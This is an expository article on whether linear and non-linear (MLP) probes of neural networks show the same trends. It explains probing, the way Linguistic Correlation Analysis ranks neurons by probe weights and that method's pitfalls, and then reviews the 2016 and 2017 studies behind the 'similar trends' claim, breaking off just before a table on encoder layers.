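# Do linear and non-linear probes of neural networks show the same trends?

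## What a probe is and why its form matters

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's activations, the numbers inside the network, to find out what information they contain. For example, if a probe can use a language model's activations to predict whether a word is a noun or a verb, those activations contain information about word class. A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations. A non-linear probe can combine them in other ways, and is usually a small neural network itself (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP). Researchers who study individual neurons mostly choose linear probes because they can read the weights as a measure of each neuron's importance. They often add that non-linear probes have shown similar trends.

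A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the new list on. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses the word neuron for a single position in such a list. Each layer of the language model BERT-base has 768 neurons in this sense. For each word of the input, every neuron has a value called its activation, and the layer's 768 activations form its representation of that word. Researchers sometimes join the lists from several layers end to end into one long representation.

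Some neurons can be understood by looking at the words that activate them most. In a network that translates English into French, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, found a neuron whose top ten words were nine names of months and "presidential". But inspecting thousands of neurons this way is impractical, as Sajjad and colleagues point out, and it misses properties that a group of neurons encodes jointly. Probes avoid both problems, but they need labelled data.

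### The probing procedure

The researcher freezes the parameters of a trained network and runs labelled text through it. For each word, the researcher records the network's representation and pairs it with the word's label, such as "verb". The researcher then trains the probe on these pairs to predict the label from the representation, which changes only the probe's weights, and measures its accuracy on held-out examples that were not in the training data.

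Dalvi and colleagues trained their probes on 20,000 sentences and tested them on 4,000 others. Using representations from a translation network, the probe labelled the parts of speech of 93.5% of English words correctly. A baseline rule that gives every word its most frequent tag, and gives unknown words the most frequent tag overall, did almost as well without the network, scoring 91.6%. The probes scored below this baseline in two of the study's twelve combinations of network, language and property.

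Researchers have to choose a baseline to compare a probe's score with. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) critical review of the method, lists always predicting the most frequent label, using simpler representations such as fixed word vectors that ignore context, and probing a copy of the network with random weights. Some researchers also set a ceiling, such as human performance. In Belinkov's formal account, a probe's score depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe and the probe's training data. Researchers usually want to draw a conclusion about the network alone, so they have to know what the probe contributes.

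### The linear probe and the one-hidden-layer probe

Let z be the representation of a word. A linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wz + b)

where W is a table of weights with one row per label and one column per neuron, and b holds one constant per label. Multiplying a label's row by z, neuron by neuron, and adding up the products and the constant gives that label's score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by their sum.

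The simplest common non-linear probe puts one hidden layer in between. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it, leaving out the constants, as

p = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁z))

Here W₁ computes a set of intermediate values called hidden units, ReLU replaces every negative value with zero, and W₂ turns the result into label scores. ReLU is the only non-linear step. Without it, W₂ and W₁ would multiply into a single table of weights, and the probe would be linear.

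A linear probe can miss a property that a non-linear probe detects. Suppose two neurons have activations z₁ and z₂ that are always 0 or 1, and the property holds when exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe predicts the property when its score, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b, is positive. The score must be positive when only one neuron is on, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. It must be negative when both are off or both are on, so b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. No choice of weights and bias satisfies both. A probe with two hidden units can compute ReLU(z₁ − z₂) + ReLU(z₂ − z₁), which is 1 when the neurons differ and 0 when they match.

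The toy case also shows why people who study neurons care about the probe's form. In a linear probe, raising one neuron's activation by one unit changes a label's score by that neuron's weight, regardless of the other neurons' activations. In the non-linear solution, raising the first neuron from 0 to 1 raises the score if the second is off and lowers it if the second is on, so no single number describes the first neuron's contribution.

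The two forms also differ in size. The parameter counts below are for a representation of 768 neurons and a task with 40 labels. The non-linear probe has 1,000 hidden units, the default width in Hewitt and Liang's experiments.

| Probe | Weights | Constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40 × 768 = 30,720 | 40 | 30,760 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 1,000 × 768 + 40 × 1,000 = 808,000 | 1,040 | 809,040 |
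| One hidden layer, 10 units | 10 × 768 + 40 × 10 = 8,080 | 50 | 8,130 |

At the default width, the non-linear probe has about 26 times as many parameters as the linear one. But parameter count is only a rough guide to a probe's capacity, meaning the range of input-label mappings it can learn. The ten-unit probe has about a quarter as many parameters as the linear probe, yet it can learn the two-neuron pattern, which no linear probe can learn.

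### Where the name comes from

The term "linear classifier probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), but Belinkov traces the practice to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors. Alain and Bengio attached a separate linear probe to each of many layers in an image classifier and trained each probe to predict the same classes as the network. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once.

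Alain and Bengio's clearest result comes from ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe on the raw input was wrong 99% of the time, barely better than guessing. The error was 94% after the first block they measured and 31% after the last, and it fell at every step in between except one, where it rose by one percentage point. Inception v3, another image network, showed the same steady improvement, though each probe there received only 1,000 randomly chosen activations because some layers have too many to use them all. The steady improvement surprised them because the training objective is applied directly only at the last layer.

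Linear separability, meaning how well weighted sums can tell the classes apart, rises through the layers of ResNet-50. This is consistent with information theory, which implies that a layer cannot contain information about the image that the previous layer lacked, because it computes its output from the previous layer's output. Alain and Bengio distinguish the amount of information from how convenient it is to use. They print a photograph of a lion next to the raw code of an image file. The code holds more information, but only the photograph would help someone who needed to escape from a lion.

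In an experiment on handwritten digits, the layers of a small, untrained network with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe can therefore do better on a later layer even though the network has learned nothing, which is one reason to include a random-weight baseline.

Alain and Bengio called multi-layer probes premature, though people had suggested them several times. Training a linear probe is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. A probe with hidden layers loses that guarantee. This argument concerns how reliably a probe measures rather than how easily its weights can be read.

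### Decodable, easily decodable and used

A good probe score might support any of three claims about the network, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that some classifier can predict it from the representation. This is often close to trivial, because if a representation preserves its whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough labelled examples can learn any task from it, as Hewitt and Liang observe. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the property is absent, because a different probe might have succeeded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, lists "low accuracy, so the property is absent" among the improper uses of probing.

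A more informative claim is that the property is easily decodable, meaning that a classifier of limited power can predict it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise. They fix a family of predictors, such as all linear ones, and define the usable information as the amount by which access to the representation reduces the family's uncertainty about the property:

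usable information = (uncertainty without the representation) − (uncertainty with it)

Both terms refer to the best that any member of the family can do. Unlike ordinary information, this quantity can increase through computation, which is consistent with the ResNet-50 result. It also depends on the family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation that encodes a property in a highly non-linear form may hold a lot of information in total but little that a simple predictor can use. Linear and non-linear probes therefore measure different quantities, and only experiments can show whether the two rise and fall together. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) recommends that researchers state their research goal and choose how expressive a probe should be based on that goal.

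The strongest claim is that the network uses the property, so that its output would change if the information were removed. A probe cannot establish this by itself, because it is a separate classifier that plays no part in the network's computation. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes can find. They trained a series of linear probes on the final representations, deleting the directions each probe relied on before training the next, until linear probes did almost no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words.

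Probes found the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label. Deleting that information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Probes found fine-grained part-of-speech information with 90% accuracy, and deleting it cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy only to 56%, so the size of the deletion explains only part of the drop. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate with importance for word prediction. However, the test removes only what linear probes can find, and only at the end of the network, while Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

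A network can also use information that probes read poorly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied an image network that counts objects. They copied activations from one image's run into another's to see whether the count changed. In the middle layers, copying the activations of patches containing objects changed the count, even though probes got only weak results from those patches. In the last layers, linear probes could read the count from the same patches more than 90% of the time, but copying their activations had no effect on the network's answer.

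Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe's weights as well as its accuracy. They studied a linear probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, and used a second trained network to break the model's activations down into 16,384 features. Of the 100 features that aligned best with the probe's weights, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's true-or-false answer, as measured by its sensitivity to them. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%. This is one probe on one model, and the features are not single neurons. Still, all three studies used linear probes, so choosing a linear probe does not by itself ensure that the model uses the information the probe decodes.

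### The justification for linear probes

Most early probing work studied whole representations. Dalvi and colleagues (AAAI 2019) extended it to single neurons with Linguistic Correlation Analysis, which ranks neurons by the weights of a linear probe. They chose a linear model because it is explainable, meaning that a researcher can read the importance of each neuron directly from the learned weights. They added that earlier work had found "similar trends" in performance with non-linear models, citing two studies from 2016 and 2017.

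The defence rests on two premises. The first is that the size of a neuron's weight in a linear probe measures how important that neuron is for the property, which is the reason for wanting a linear probe. The second is that swapping a linear probe for a non-linear one may change the scores but not the trend across layers or models, so little is lost by using a linear one. However, the trends come from whole representations, while the weights belong to single neurons, so the argument also needs some link between the two.

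A powerful probe may also score well because it has memorised which labels go with which words. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks, which have random labels, to detect this. Many researchers consider the risk of memorisation a separate reason to prefer linear probes. The risk also matters when comparing trends between linear and non-linear probes, because part of a non-linear probe's score may come from the probe itself rather than from the network's representations.

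Researchers still defend linear probes with two arguments. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses both. It chose linear probes because a non-linear probe might solve the task on its own, and it reported that MLP probes raised accuracy in preliminary experiments without changing any conclusion.

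## How a linear probe's weights become a ranking of neurons

Linguistic Correlation Analysis (LCA) assumes that the size of a neuron's weight in a linear probe measures the neuron's importance. Dalvi and colleagues developed it on recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* (2022) gives the fullest account of the method. In it, Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad applied LCA to BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three language models of the same size. They joined the embedding layer, which supplies the starting vector for each piece of a word, to the twelve layers above it, so that a single probe assigns weights to all 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons.

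### Training the probe with two penalties

LCA trains a linear probe by choosing the weights θ that minimise

loss = −Σ log P(correct label | word) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The first sum is the cross-entropy loss over the training words. A word adds 0.11 to the loss if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if that probability is only 0.1. The other two sums penalise large weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty.

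The L1 penalty, λ₁ Σ|θ|, pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, whatever its size. A weight stays large only if it reduces the cross-entropy by more than it adds to the penalty, so many weights end up at or near zero. The L2 penalty, λ₂ Σθ², pulls harder on larger weights and hardly at all on small ones, so it shrinks weights without making them zero. Zou and Hastie (2005) proposed combining the two penalties for data with many variables in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. They found that the elastic net tends to keep or drop strongly correlated variables together. Dalvi and colleagues chose it because they expected a network to contain both single neurons that specialise in a property and groups of neurons that encode one jointly.

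The penalties affect the ranking as well as the accuracy. In their survey of neuron analysis, Sajjad and colleagues note that L1 makes a probe pick out a few specialised neurons, while L2 makes it pick out groups. The choice of penalties therefore partly determines whether a network appears to concentrate a property in a few neurons.

Accuracy gives only limited help with that choice. On English part-of-speech tagging, Dalvi and colleagues' probe scored 94.01% without penalties and 93.40% with both strengths at 0.00001, the values they picked by hand. Only much stronger penalties did serious damage: an L1 strength of 0.01 alone cut accuracy to 47.73%, though the same L2 strength left it at 91.28%. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, found picking by hand cumbersome and error-prone, and replaced it with an automatic search.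 For each pair of strengths, the search trains a probe, ranks the neurons and computes

S = 0.5 (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 (A_unpenalised − A_penalised)

A_top is the accuracy when all activations outside the top 20% of neurons are set to zero, and A_bottom is the same for the bottom 20%. The second bracket is the accuracy lost to the penalties when the probe has all the neurons. The search keeps the pair of penalty strengths with the highest score, so one extra point of separation between top and bottom makes up for one lost point of accuracy. The 2022 study tries seven values for each strength, giving 49 pairs.

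### From weights to one ranking

For a single label, LCA sorts the neurons by absolute weight, because a large negative weight is also informative. Dalvi and colleagues show a neuron in a translation network that takes large positive values on verbs like "supports" and large negative values on past-tense verbs. Such a neuron can have a positive weight for one label and a negative weight for another.

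A task such as part-of-speech tagging has dozens of labels, so LCA has to merge dozens of lists. It does this using weight mass, the sum of the absolute weights for a label. The algorithm starts with a small share of the mass and, for each label, takes the highest-weighted neurons that together make up that share. It puts these neurons at the top of the ranking. It then raises the share and appends any new neurons, repeating this until the share reaches 100%.

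Suppose there are four neurons and two labels, with the weights below. The absolute weights for each label add up to 10.

| Neuron | Weight for "noun" | Weight for "verb" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | −3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −2 |
| D | 1 | 6 |

At a share of 50%, neuron A is enough for "noun" and neuron D is enough for "verb", so A and D come first in the ranking. At 80%, "noun" also requires B and "verb" also requires C, so B and C come next. The algorithm does not order neurons added at the same step, but this matters less when the steps are small.

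This merging treats rare and common labels the same. Each label's top neuron enters the ranking at the start, even for a label like "interjection" that very few words have. A neuron with a moderate weight for every label may enter much later, even though removing it could reduce overall accuracy more than removing the top neuron for a rare label.

Weight mass also gives a rough count of how many neurons a label needs. Dalvi and colleagues found that 25% of a label's mass came from several dozen neurons for nouns and verbs, but only a couple for the names of months. This contrast is plausible because there are only twelve months, but the exact counts depend on the penalties.

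The L2 penalty, rather than the data, also determines which labels a neuron appears to matter for. Softmax depends only on the differences between label scores, so a probe with two labels makes identical predictions whether a neuron's weights are 2 for "noun" and −2 for "verb", or 4 and 0. With 2 and −2, the neuron counts equally for both labels, while with 4 and 0 it counts only for nouns. The L1 sum is 4 in both cases, but the L2 sum is 8 for the even split and 16 for the uneven one, so the L2 penalty favors the even split.

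### Testing the ranking

Durrani and colleagues tested LCA's rankings in two ways. In the ablation test, they trained a probe on all 9,984 neurons, then set the activations of all but a chosen 20% to zero in the test data, without retraining the probe. In the retraining test, they trained a new probe on only the chosen neurons.

For the retraining test, they first looked for a minimal set of neurons. They added neurons from the top of the ranking, 1% at a time, and retrained the probe until its accuracy was within one percentage point of the full probe's. Part-of-speech tagging and semantic tagging, which labels words with categories such as person or event, needed 5% of the neurons, or 499. Chunking, which marks where phrases begin and continue, needed 10%. They then retrained one probe on the same number of random neurons and another on the same number of bottom-ranked neurons. The table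 gives the accuracies for BERT in percent.

| Neurons the probe receives | Part of speech | Semantic tags | Chunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.16 | 92.11 | 95.01 |
| Top 20%, no retraining | 90.16 | 84.32 | 89.01 |
| Random 20%, no retraining | 28.45 | 64.28 | 75.83 |
| Bottom 20%, no retraining | 16.86 | 59.02 | 66.82 |
| Top 5% (chunking 10%), retrained | 95.92 | 92.18 | 94.99 |
| Random 5% (10%), retrained | 94.12 | 90.01 | 92.57 |
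| Bottom 5% (10%), retrained | 93.20 | 90.00 | 91.60 |

The ablation results show that the trained probe gets most of its part-of-speech accuracy from the top-ranked neurons, which confirms that the ranking describes the probe well. Some of the gap between the top 20% and the bottom 20% comes from tuning, though, because the search for penalty strengths favours settings that separate them. The test is also weak evidence of where the network holds the information. A probe that loses four fifths of its inputs gets data unlike what it was trained on, so it may fail even if the remaining neurons would be enough for a new probe.

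The retraining results support this. On part-of-speech tagging, the original probe scored 16.86% with the bottom 20% of neurons, but a new probe reached 93.20% with only the bottom 5%, and 94.12% with random neurons. The top 5% therefore match the full network mostly because BERT is redundant. Durrani and colleagues also conclude that many subsets of neurons carry the same information.

The ranking still makes some difference. The probe on the bottom neurons makes two thirds more errors than the probe on the top ones, and small gaps matter more in part-of-speech tagging because the most-frequent-tag baseline is already high. The top neurons also gave higher selectivity, but a ranking by differences in average activation, which needs no probe, did almost as well with 95.45%.

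The ranking matters much more in some networks than in others. In multilingual BERT, English part-of-speech probes retrained on top, random and bottom neurons scored 94.60%, 94.55% and 94.48%, so the ranking made practically no difference. In Dalvi and colleagues' recurrent English language model, retrained probes scored 85.8% on the top 10% of neurons and 62.4% on the bottom 10%. The gap was largest in a version of XLNet that Durrani and colleagues trained further to judge whether a sentence answers a question, where probes scored 94.71% on the top neurons and 10.39% on the bottom ones. In BERT, after the same further training, the bottom neurons gave 93.47%.

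The size of a minimal set also depends partly on how much loss is allowed. In the 2020 study, Durrani and colleagues needed 400 BERT neurons for part-of-speech tagging when they allowed a loss of half a point, and 250 when they allowed two points. The procedure also looks only for the shortest sufficient stretch of one ranking, so a smaller set might exist elsewhere. Finding the best subset is NP-hard, as Antverg and Belinkov (2021) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, so every practical ranking is an approximation.

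### Why a probe with a hidden layer gives no such list

In a probe with one hidden layer, a neuron reaches each label score through every hidden unit. At the default width of 1,000 units, that makes 1,000 paths per label. The effect of slightly raising neuron j on the score of label k is

Σ W₂[k,h] × W₁[h,j], summed over the hidden units h that are active

A hidden unit is active when its value is above zero. Which units are active depends on the word, so the sum changes from word to word.

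Multiplying the two tables of weights and ignoring the ReLU does not solve the problem. In the earlier two-neuron example, the property holds when exactly one neuron is on. In the probe that detects this property, the first neuron has one path with a weight of +1 and another with a weight of −1. These add up to zero, which would put the neuron at the bottom of a ranking even though the probe cannot do the task without it.

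The weights into the hidden layer are no better on their own, because their size is arbitrary unless a penalty fixes it. If all the weights into a hidden unit become ten times larger and all the weights out of it ten times smaller, the probe computes the same function.

Researchers can still measure how much a non-linear probe depends on each neuron. In permutation methods, they shuffle one neuron's activations among the test words and record how much accuracy falls. In the two-neuron example, if each neuron is on for a random half of the words, shuffling either one cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%. The method works for any probe, but for BERT it takes 9,984 rounds of testing, one per neuron. It can also miss neurons that duplicate each other, because the probe may still get the signal from the unshuffled copy.

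Attribution methods instead divide the score for a single word among the neurons. Durrani and colleagues list two such methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, among others. Integrated Gradients moves the activations in a straight line from a baseline, such as all zeros, to their actual values, and multiplies each neuron's total change by the average slope of the score along the way. SHAP starts from a reference input and switches the neurons to their actual values one at a time, then averages the change in score from switching each neuron over the different possible orders. Both give one number per neuron per word, so to get a ranking, the researcher must also choose a baseline and a way of averaging over words. These choices can affect the result. In the two-neuron example, the slope for the first neuron is +1 when only that neuron is on and −1 when only the second is on, so the plain average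 is zero while the average absolute value is one.

A non-linear probe can yield a ranking of neurons, but not directly from its weights. A linear probe has the advantage of giving one fixed number per neuron and label without extra computation, though that number may not measure the neuron's importance.

### Activation scale

Suppose neuron A has activations of 0 or 1, and neuron B has activations of 0 or 0.1. Both are equally informative about whether a word is a noun, and each should raise the noun score by 2 when it is on. Neuron A then needs a weight of 2, while neuron B needs a weight of 20, because 20 × 0.1 = 2. Sorting by absolute weight ranks B far above A, although they have the same effect on the score.

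Penalties can reverse this bias. A weight of 20 adds ten times as much to the L1 sum as a weight of 2, and a hundred times as much to the L2 sum. Training therefore shrinks B's weight much more than A's, and strong penalties may remove B altogether. So a neuron with small activations can rank too high or too low, depending on the penalties.

Integrated Gradients would avoid the first error. For a linear probe's scores, it reduces to the weight times the neuron's distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, this product is 2 for both neurons when they are on. But Integrated Gradients cannot restore a weight that the penalties have shrunk.

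Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, derived the same inverse relation between weight and scale for logistic regression, the kind of classifier that LCA uses. They studied image networks, where researchers often treat a linear classifier's weights as the direction in which a network represents a concept. Putting all the neurons on a common scale before training is the obvious remedy, but they note that researchers commonly skip it.

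Scale makes a real difference to LCA's findings. Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, ran LCA on part-of-speech tagging twice, first with raw activations and then with standardised ones. To standardise a neuron, they subtracted its mean activation and divided by its standard deviation:

standardised activation = (activation − mean) / standard deviation

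With raw activations, BERT's last layer supplied fewer of the top neurons than any other layer. After standardisation, it was among the layers that supplied the most. XLNet's embedding layer went from supplying none of the top neurons to supplying more than any other layer. The network and the words were the same in both runs. In the later study, Durrani and colleagues report that XLNet's embedding layer contributes very little for any task, which agrees with the raw result. Since standardisation reversed that result, the layer's low contribution may not be a fact about XLNet.

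Standardising is probably the better default for comparing neurons across layers, but it erases differences in how much neurons vary, which Sajjad and colleagues point out may be a sign of their importance in the network. It can also amplify noise in neurons that barely vary. They suggest this is why standardising lowered scores on word-similarity tasks in RoBERTa's last two layers.

### Neurons that share a signal

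Now suppose that neurons A and B have identical activations of 0 or 1, and that together they must raise a label's score by 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 give the same predictions, so the choice of weights depends on the penalties.

| Weights for A and B | L1 sum | L2 sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

The L1 penalty is the same for all of these solutions. Real neurons are never perfect copies, and a slight difference in noise can be enough for L1 to keep one and drop the other. In a talk on the elastic net, Zou listed L1's tendency to select one variable from a group as one of its limitations. The L2 penalty is lowest at the even split, and so is the elastic net penalty, because its L1 part is the same for every solution.

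Both outcomes can mislead a researcher who reads the weights as importance. Suppose a third neuron, C, carries a different signal and has a weight of 1.5. If L1 keeps only A, the ranking is A, C, B, and B looks irrelevant even though it carries the same information as A. If L2 splits the weight evenly between A and B, C ranks first. With ten copies of the signal instead of two, each copy would get a weight of 0.2 and rank far below C, even though together they contribute more to the score than C does.

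Scale and duplication can also affect the ranking together. If B is a copy of A at a tenth of the size, the L2 penalty is smallest when A's weight is about 1.98 and B's is about 0.20. B then ranks well below A, although both neurons carry the same information.

This problem does occur in BERT, which is highly redundant. Neurons near the bottom of LCA's ranking have small weights, but the retraining test shows that they carry nearly enough information to do the task. A small weight may only mean that the probe could use other neurons instead.

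### What a large weight explains

A large weight does not guarantee that a neuron carries information about the property either. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed this for classifiers that decode brain recordings, and the same argument applies to probes. Suppose neuron 1 contains the signal plus unrelated background activity, and neuron 2 contains only that background activity. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The two neurons therefore tie when ranked by absolute weight, even though neuron 2 contains no information about the property.

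The uninformative input can even rank first. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, one recording channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct answer and another has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier raises the correlation to 0.92 by giving the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. They add that non-linear models have the same problem, so switching to an MLP would not help.

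Their remedy for linear models is to convert the weights into a pattern, which describes how strongly each input reflects the signal. In the second example, the pattern is zero for the uninformative channel. Pahde and colleagues compared weights with a closely related pattern, based on how each neuron's activation varies with the label. They added known concepts to images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. They then compared a network's activations with and without the concept to find the true direction, which they used as the reference.

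The patterns came closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on all three datasets. However, the weights were better at separating images with the concept from those without it. In the timestamp example, the neurons with the largest entries in the pattern responded to the timestamp, while some of those with the largest weights responded to other features. Rescaling the activations brought the weights closer to the true direction, but the patterns were still closer.

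The weights still explain the probe exactly, because a researcher can use them to calculate how much each neuron adds to a label's score for any word. To read the ranking as a description of the network, the researcher must assume that the neurons have comparable scales, that the probe has not split a shared signal among several neurons or chosen arbitrarily between duplicates, and that large weights reflect the signal rather than the removal of background. Calling the top neurons important to the network also requires assuming that its later layers use them for the labelled property. Durrani and colleagues acknowledge that whether later layers do this is still largely unknown for single neurons.

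In an early check, Dalvi and colleagues set neurons to zero in an English-to-French translation network. They compared LCA's rankings with one that ignores linguistic properties and ranks neurons by how closely their activations match those of some neuron in separately trained networks. Removing LCA's top neurons damaged translation more than removing the other ranking's bottom neurons, but less than removing that ranking's top neurons. LCA's top neurons therefore mattered somewhat for translation but were not the most important ones.

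## What "similar trends" means and where the claim comes from

Two probes can show "similar trends" in several ways, and evidence for one kind of similarity may say nothing about another.

### Three versions of the claim

Equal accuracy would mean that both probes get the same score on every representation. The MLP's hidden layer would then add nothing, because the linear probe's weighted sums would already extract everything the MLP can.

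"Similar trends" could mean that both probes rank the conditions in the same order, where the conditions are whatever the researcher varies, such as the layer, the network or the property. A linear probe could score five points lower than a non-linear one at every layer and still score highest at the same layer. This is the usual sense of "trend", and it is enough for finding which layer makes a property easiest to decode.

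"Same neuron ranking" would mean that both probes rely on the same neurons to the same degree. LCA's rankings hold beyond the linear probe that produced them only if this is true. Neither "equal accuracy" nor "same order" implies it, because a probe's accuracy on a layer of BERT is one number for all 768 neurons. BERT is redundant enough that two probes could reach the same accuracy using different neurons.

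### How to measure agreement

Suppose a researcher probes three layers with a linear probe and two different MLPs, and gets these made-up accuracies, in percent.

| Layer | Linear | MLP A | MLP B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 93 | 92 |
| 2 | 88 | 91 | 94 |
| 3 | 85 | 88 | 90 |

MLP A scores three points above the linear probe on every layer, so the order of the layers and the gaps between them are the same for both probes. MLP B also scores higher than the linear probe on every layer, but by 2, 6 and 5 points, and its best layer is layer 2 instead of layer 1. Knowing only that an MLP scored higher on every layer is therefore not enough to tell whether the order stayed the same.

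Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the agreement. It replaces each score with its rank and computes

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of conditions and d is the difference between a condition's two ranks. The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The linear probe and MLP A give ρ = 1. The linear probe and MLP B disagree by one rank on layer 1 and by one rank on layer 2, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

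A high rank correlation can still be misleading. Three layers have only six possible orders, so two unrelated orders would match perfectly one time in six. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between layers. If an MLP probe scored 90.2, 90.1 and 90.0, its rank correlation with the linear probe would be 1, even though its scores barely differ and the linear probe scores five points lower on layer 3 than on layer 1.

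Whether an order survives a change of probe depends on the margins. Call the MLP's lead over the linear probe on a given layer its gain. If the linear probe prefers layer 1 to layer 2, the MLP reverses them only when

gain on layer 2 − gain on layer 1 > linear score on layer 1 − linear score on layer 2

For MLP B, the left side is 6 − 2 = 4 and the right side is 90 − 88 = 2, so the layers swap. Conditions that are far apart will rarely swap, so agreement about them is weak evidence that two probes show similar trends. For example, almost any probe will do better on a task with 40 labels than on one with 2,000. Agreement about two layers half a point apart would be much stronger evidence.

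### The 2016 study of word vectors

Dalvi and colleagues cite two studies for similar trends. The earlier one, *Investigating Language Universal and Specific Properties in Word Embeddings* (Qian, Qiu and Huang, 2016), probed fixed word vectors, which ignore context. It covered up to 30 languages and used vectors of 64 neurons from three models. Two of the models, C&W and skip-gram, learn a word's vector from the words that tend to surround it. The third, a character autoencoder, learns to reproduce a word's letters, so its vectors reflect only spelling.

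For each word, they calculated how often it carries each label in an annotated corpus, and trained probes to predict these proportions from its vector. The linear probe was a table of weights chosen to minimise the squared error. The non-linear probe had four hidden layers of 50, 80, 80 and 50 units, with 17,600 weights before the output layer, compared with 64 weights per label in the linear probe. They trained each probe on 90% of the words and tested it on the rest.

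Qian and colleagues compare the two probes only in a footnote, where they state that the non-linear probe worked significantly better for all languages and that they report only its accuracies because of limited space. This contradicts the claim that the two probes are equally accurate. It leaves open whether they rank conditions in the same order, because one probe can be more accurate on every condition and still rank them differently, as MLP B does.

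Some of the rankings they found with the MLP are close enough that a comparison with a linear probe would have been informative. On part-of-speech tagging, C&W vectors scored highest in every language except Danish, where they tied with skip-gram, but in English they led skip-gram by only 1.8 points. On grammatical case, the ranking depends on the language. The autoencoder ranked first in Finnish (90.8%, against 86.8% for C&W) and last in Czech (66.3%, against 78.8%).

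Qian and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the two languages form words. Finnish adds case endings to nouns in a simple, regular way, while Czech endings are more complex. If complex endings are harder for a linear probe than for an MLP, the MLP's gain would be larger in Czech than in Finnish, and the order of languages or models could change. Readers cannot check this without the linear scores.

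The study examines single neurons without using either probe. For each neuron, Qian and colleagues searched for the activation threshold that best separates words with some feature from words without it. One neuron in the autoencoder scored nearly 0.9 out of 1 at detecting Indonesian words with a particular prefix and suffix. This shows that a single neuron can track a spelling feature, but it doesn't show whether a linear probe and an MLP would rely on the same neurons.

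### The 2017 study of translation networks

The phrase "similar trends" comes from the other study that Dalvi and colleagues cite, *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017). Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues trained recurrent networks to translate TED talks, using a two-layer encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation. They then froze the networks and probed them for parts of speech and for full morphological tags, which also record features such as gender and tense.

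All of their published results come from a probe with one hidden layer, usually with 500 units. They reasoned that if a representation is good, a non-linear classifier should be able to extract useful information from it. In a footnote to this argument, they say they also tried a linear classifier and saw similar trends but lower results overall, and that Qian and colleagues "reported similar findings". They don't give the linear scores or specify which comparisons they repeated with the linear probe.

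This matters because the trends in the study vary widely in size. One of the largest is the advantage of character-based networks over word-based ones. A word-based network learns a separate vector for each word, while a character-based one builds the vector from the word's letters. On Arabic text tagged by humans, the probe labelled 80.3% of parts of speech correctly using a word-based Arabic-to-English encoder and 93.7% using a character-based one. Characters help most with unfamiliar words. In Arabic-to-Hebrew networks, they raised accuracy by 14.3 points overall and by 37.6 points on words missing from the training data. On French text tagged by software, the advantage was only about one point, from 94.6% with words to 95.6% with characters.

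Attention, the mechanism that gives the decoder access to individual source words, also had a large effect. In networks trained without it, accuracy dropped from 89.6% to 74.1% on the encoder's representations and from 86.7% to 85.5% on the decoder's.

The differences between encoder layers are much smaller. The table gives part-of-speech accuracy in percent for networks that translate into English. Layer 0 is the word's vector before the encoder uses the rest of the sentence.

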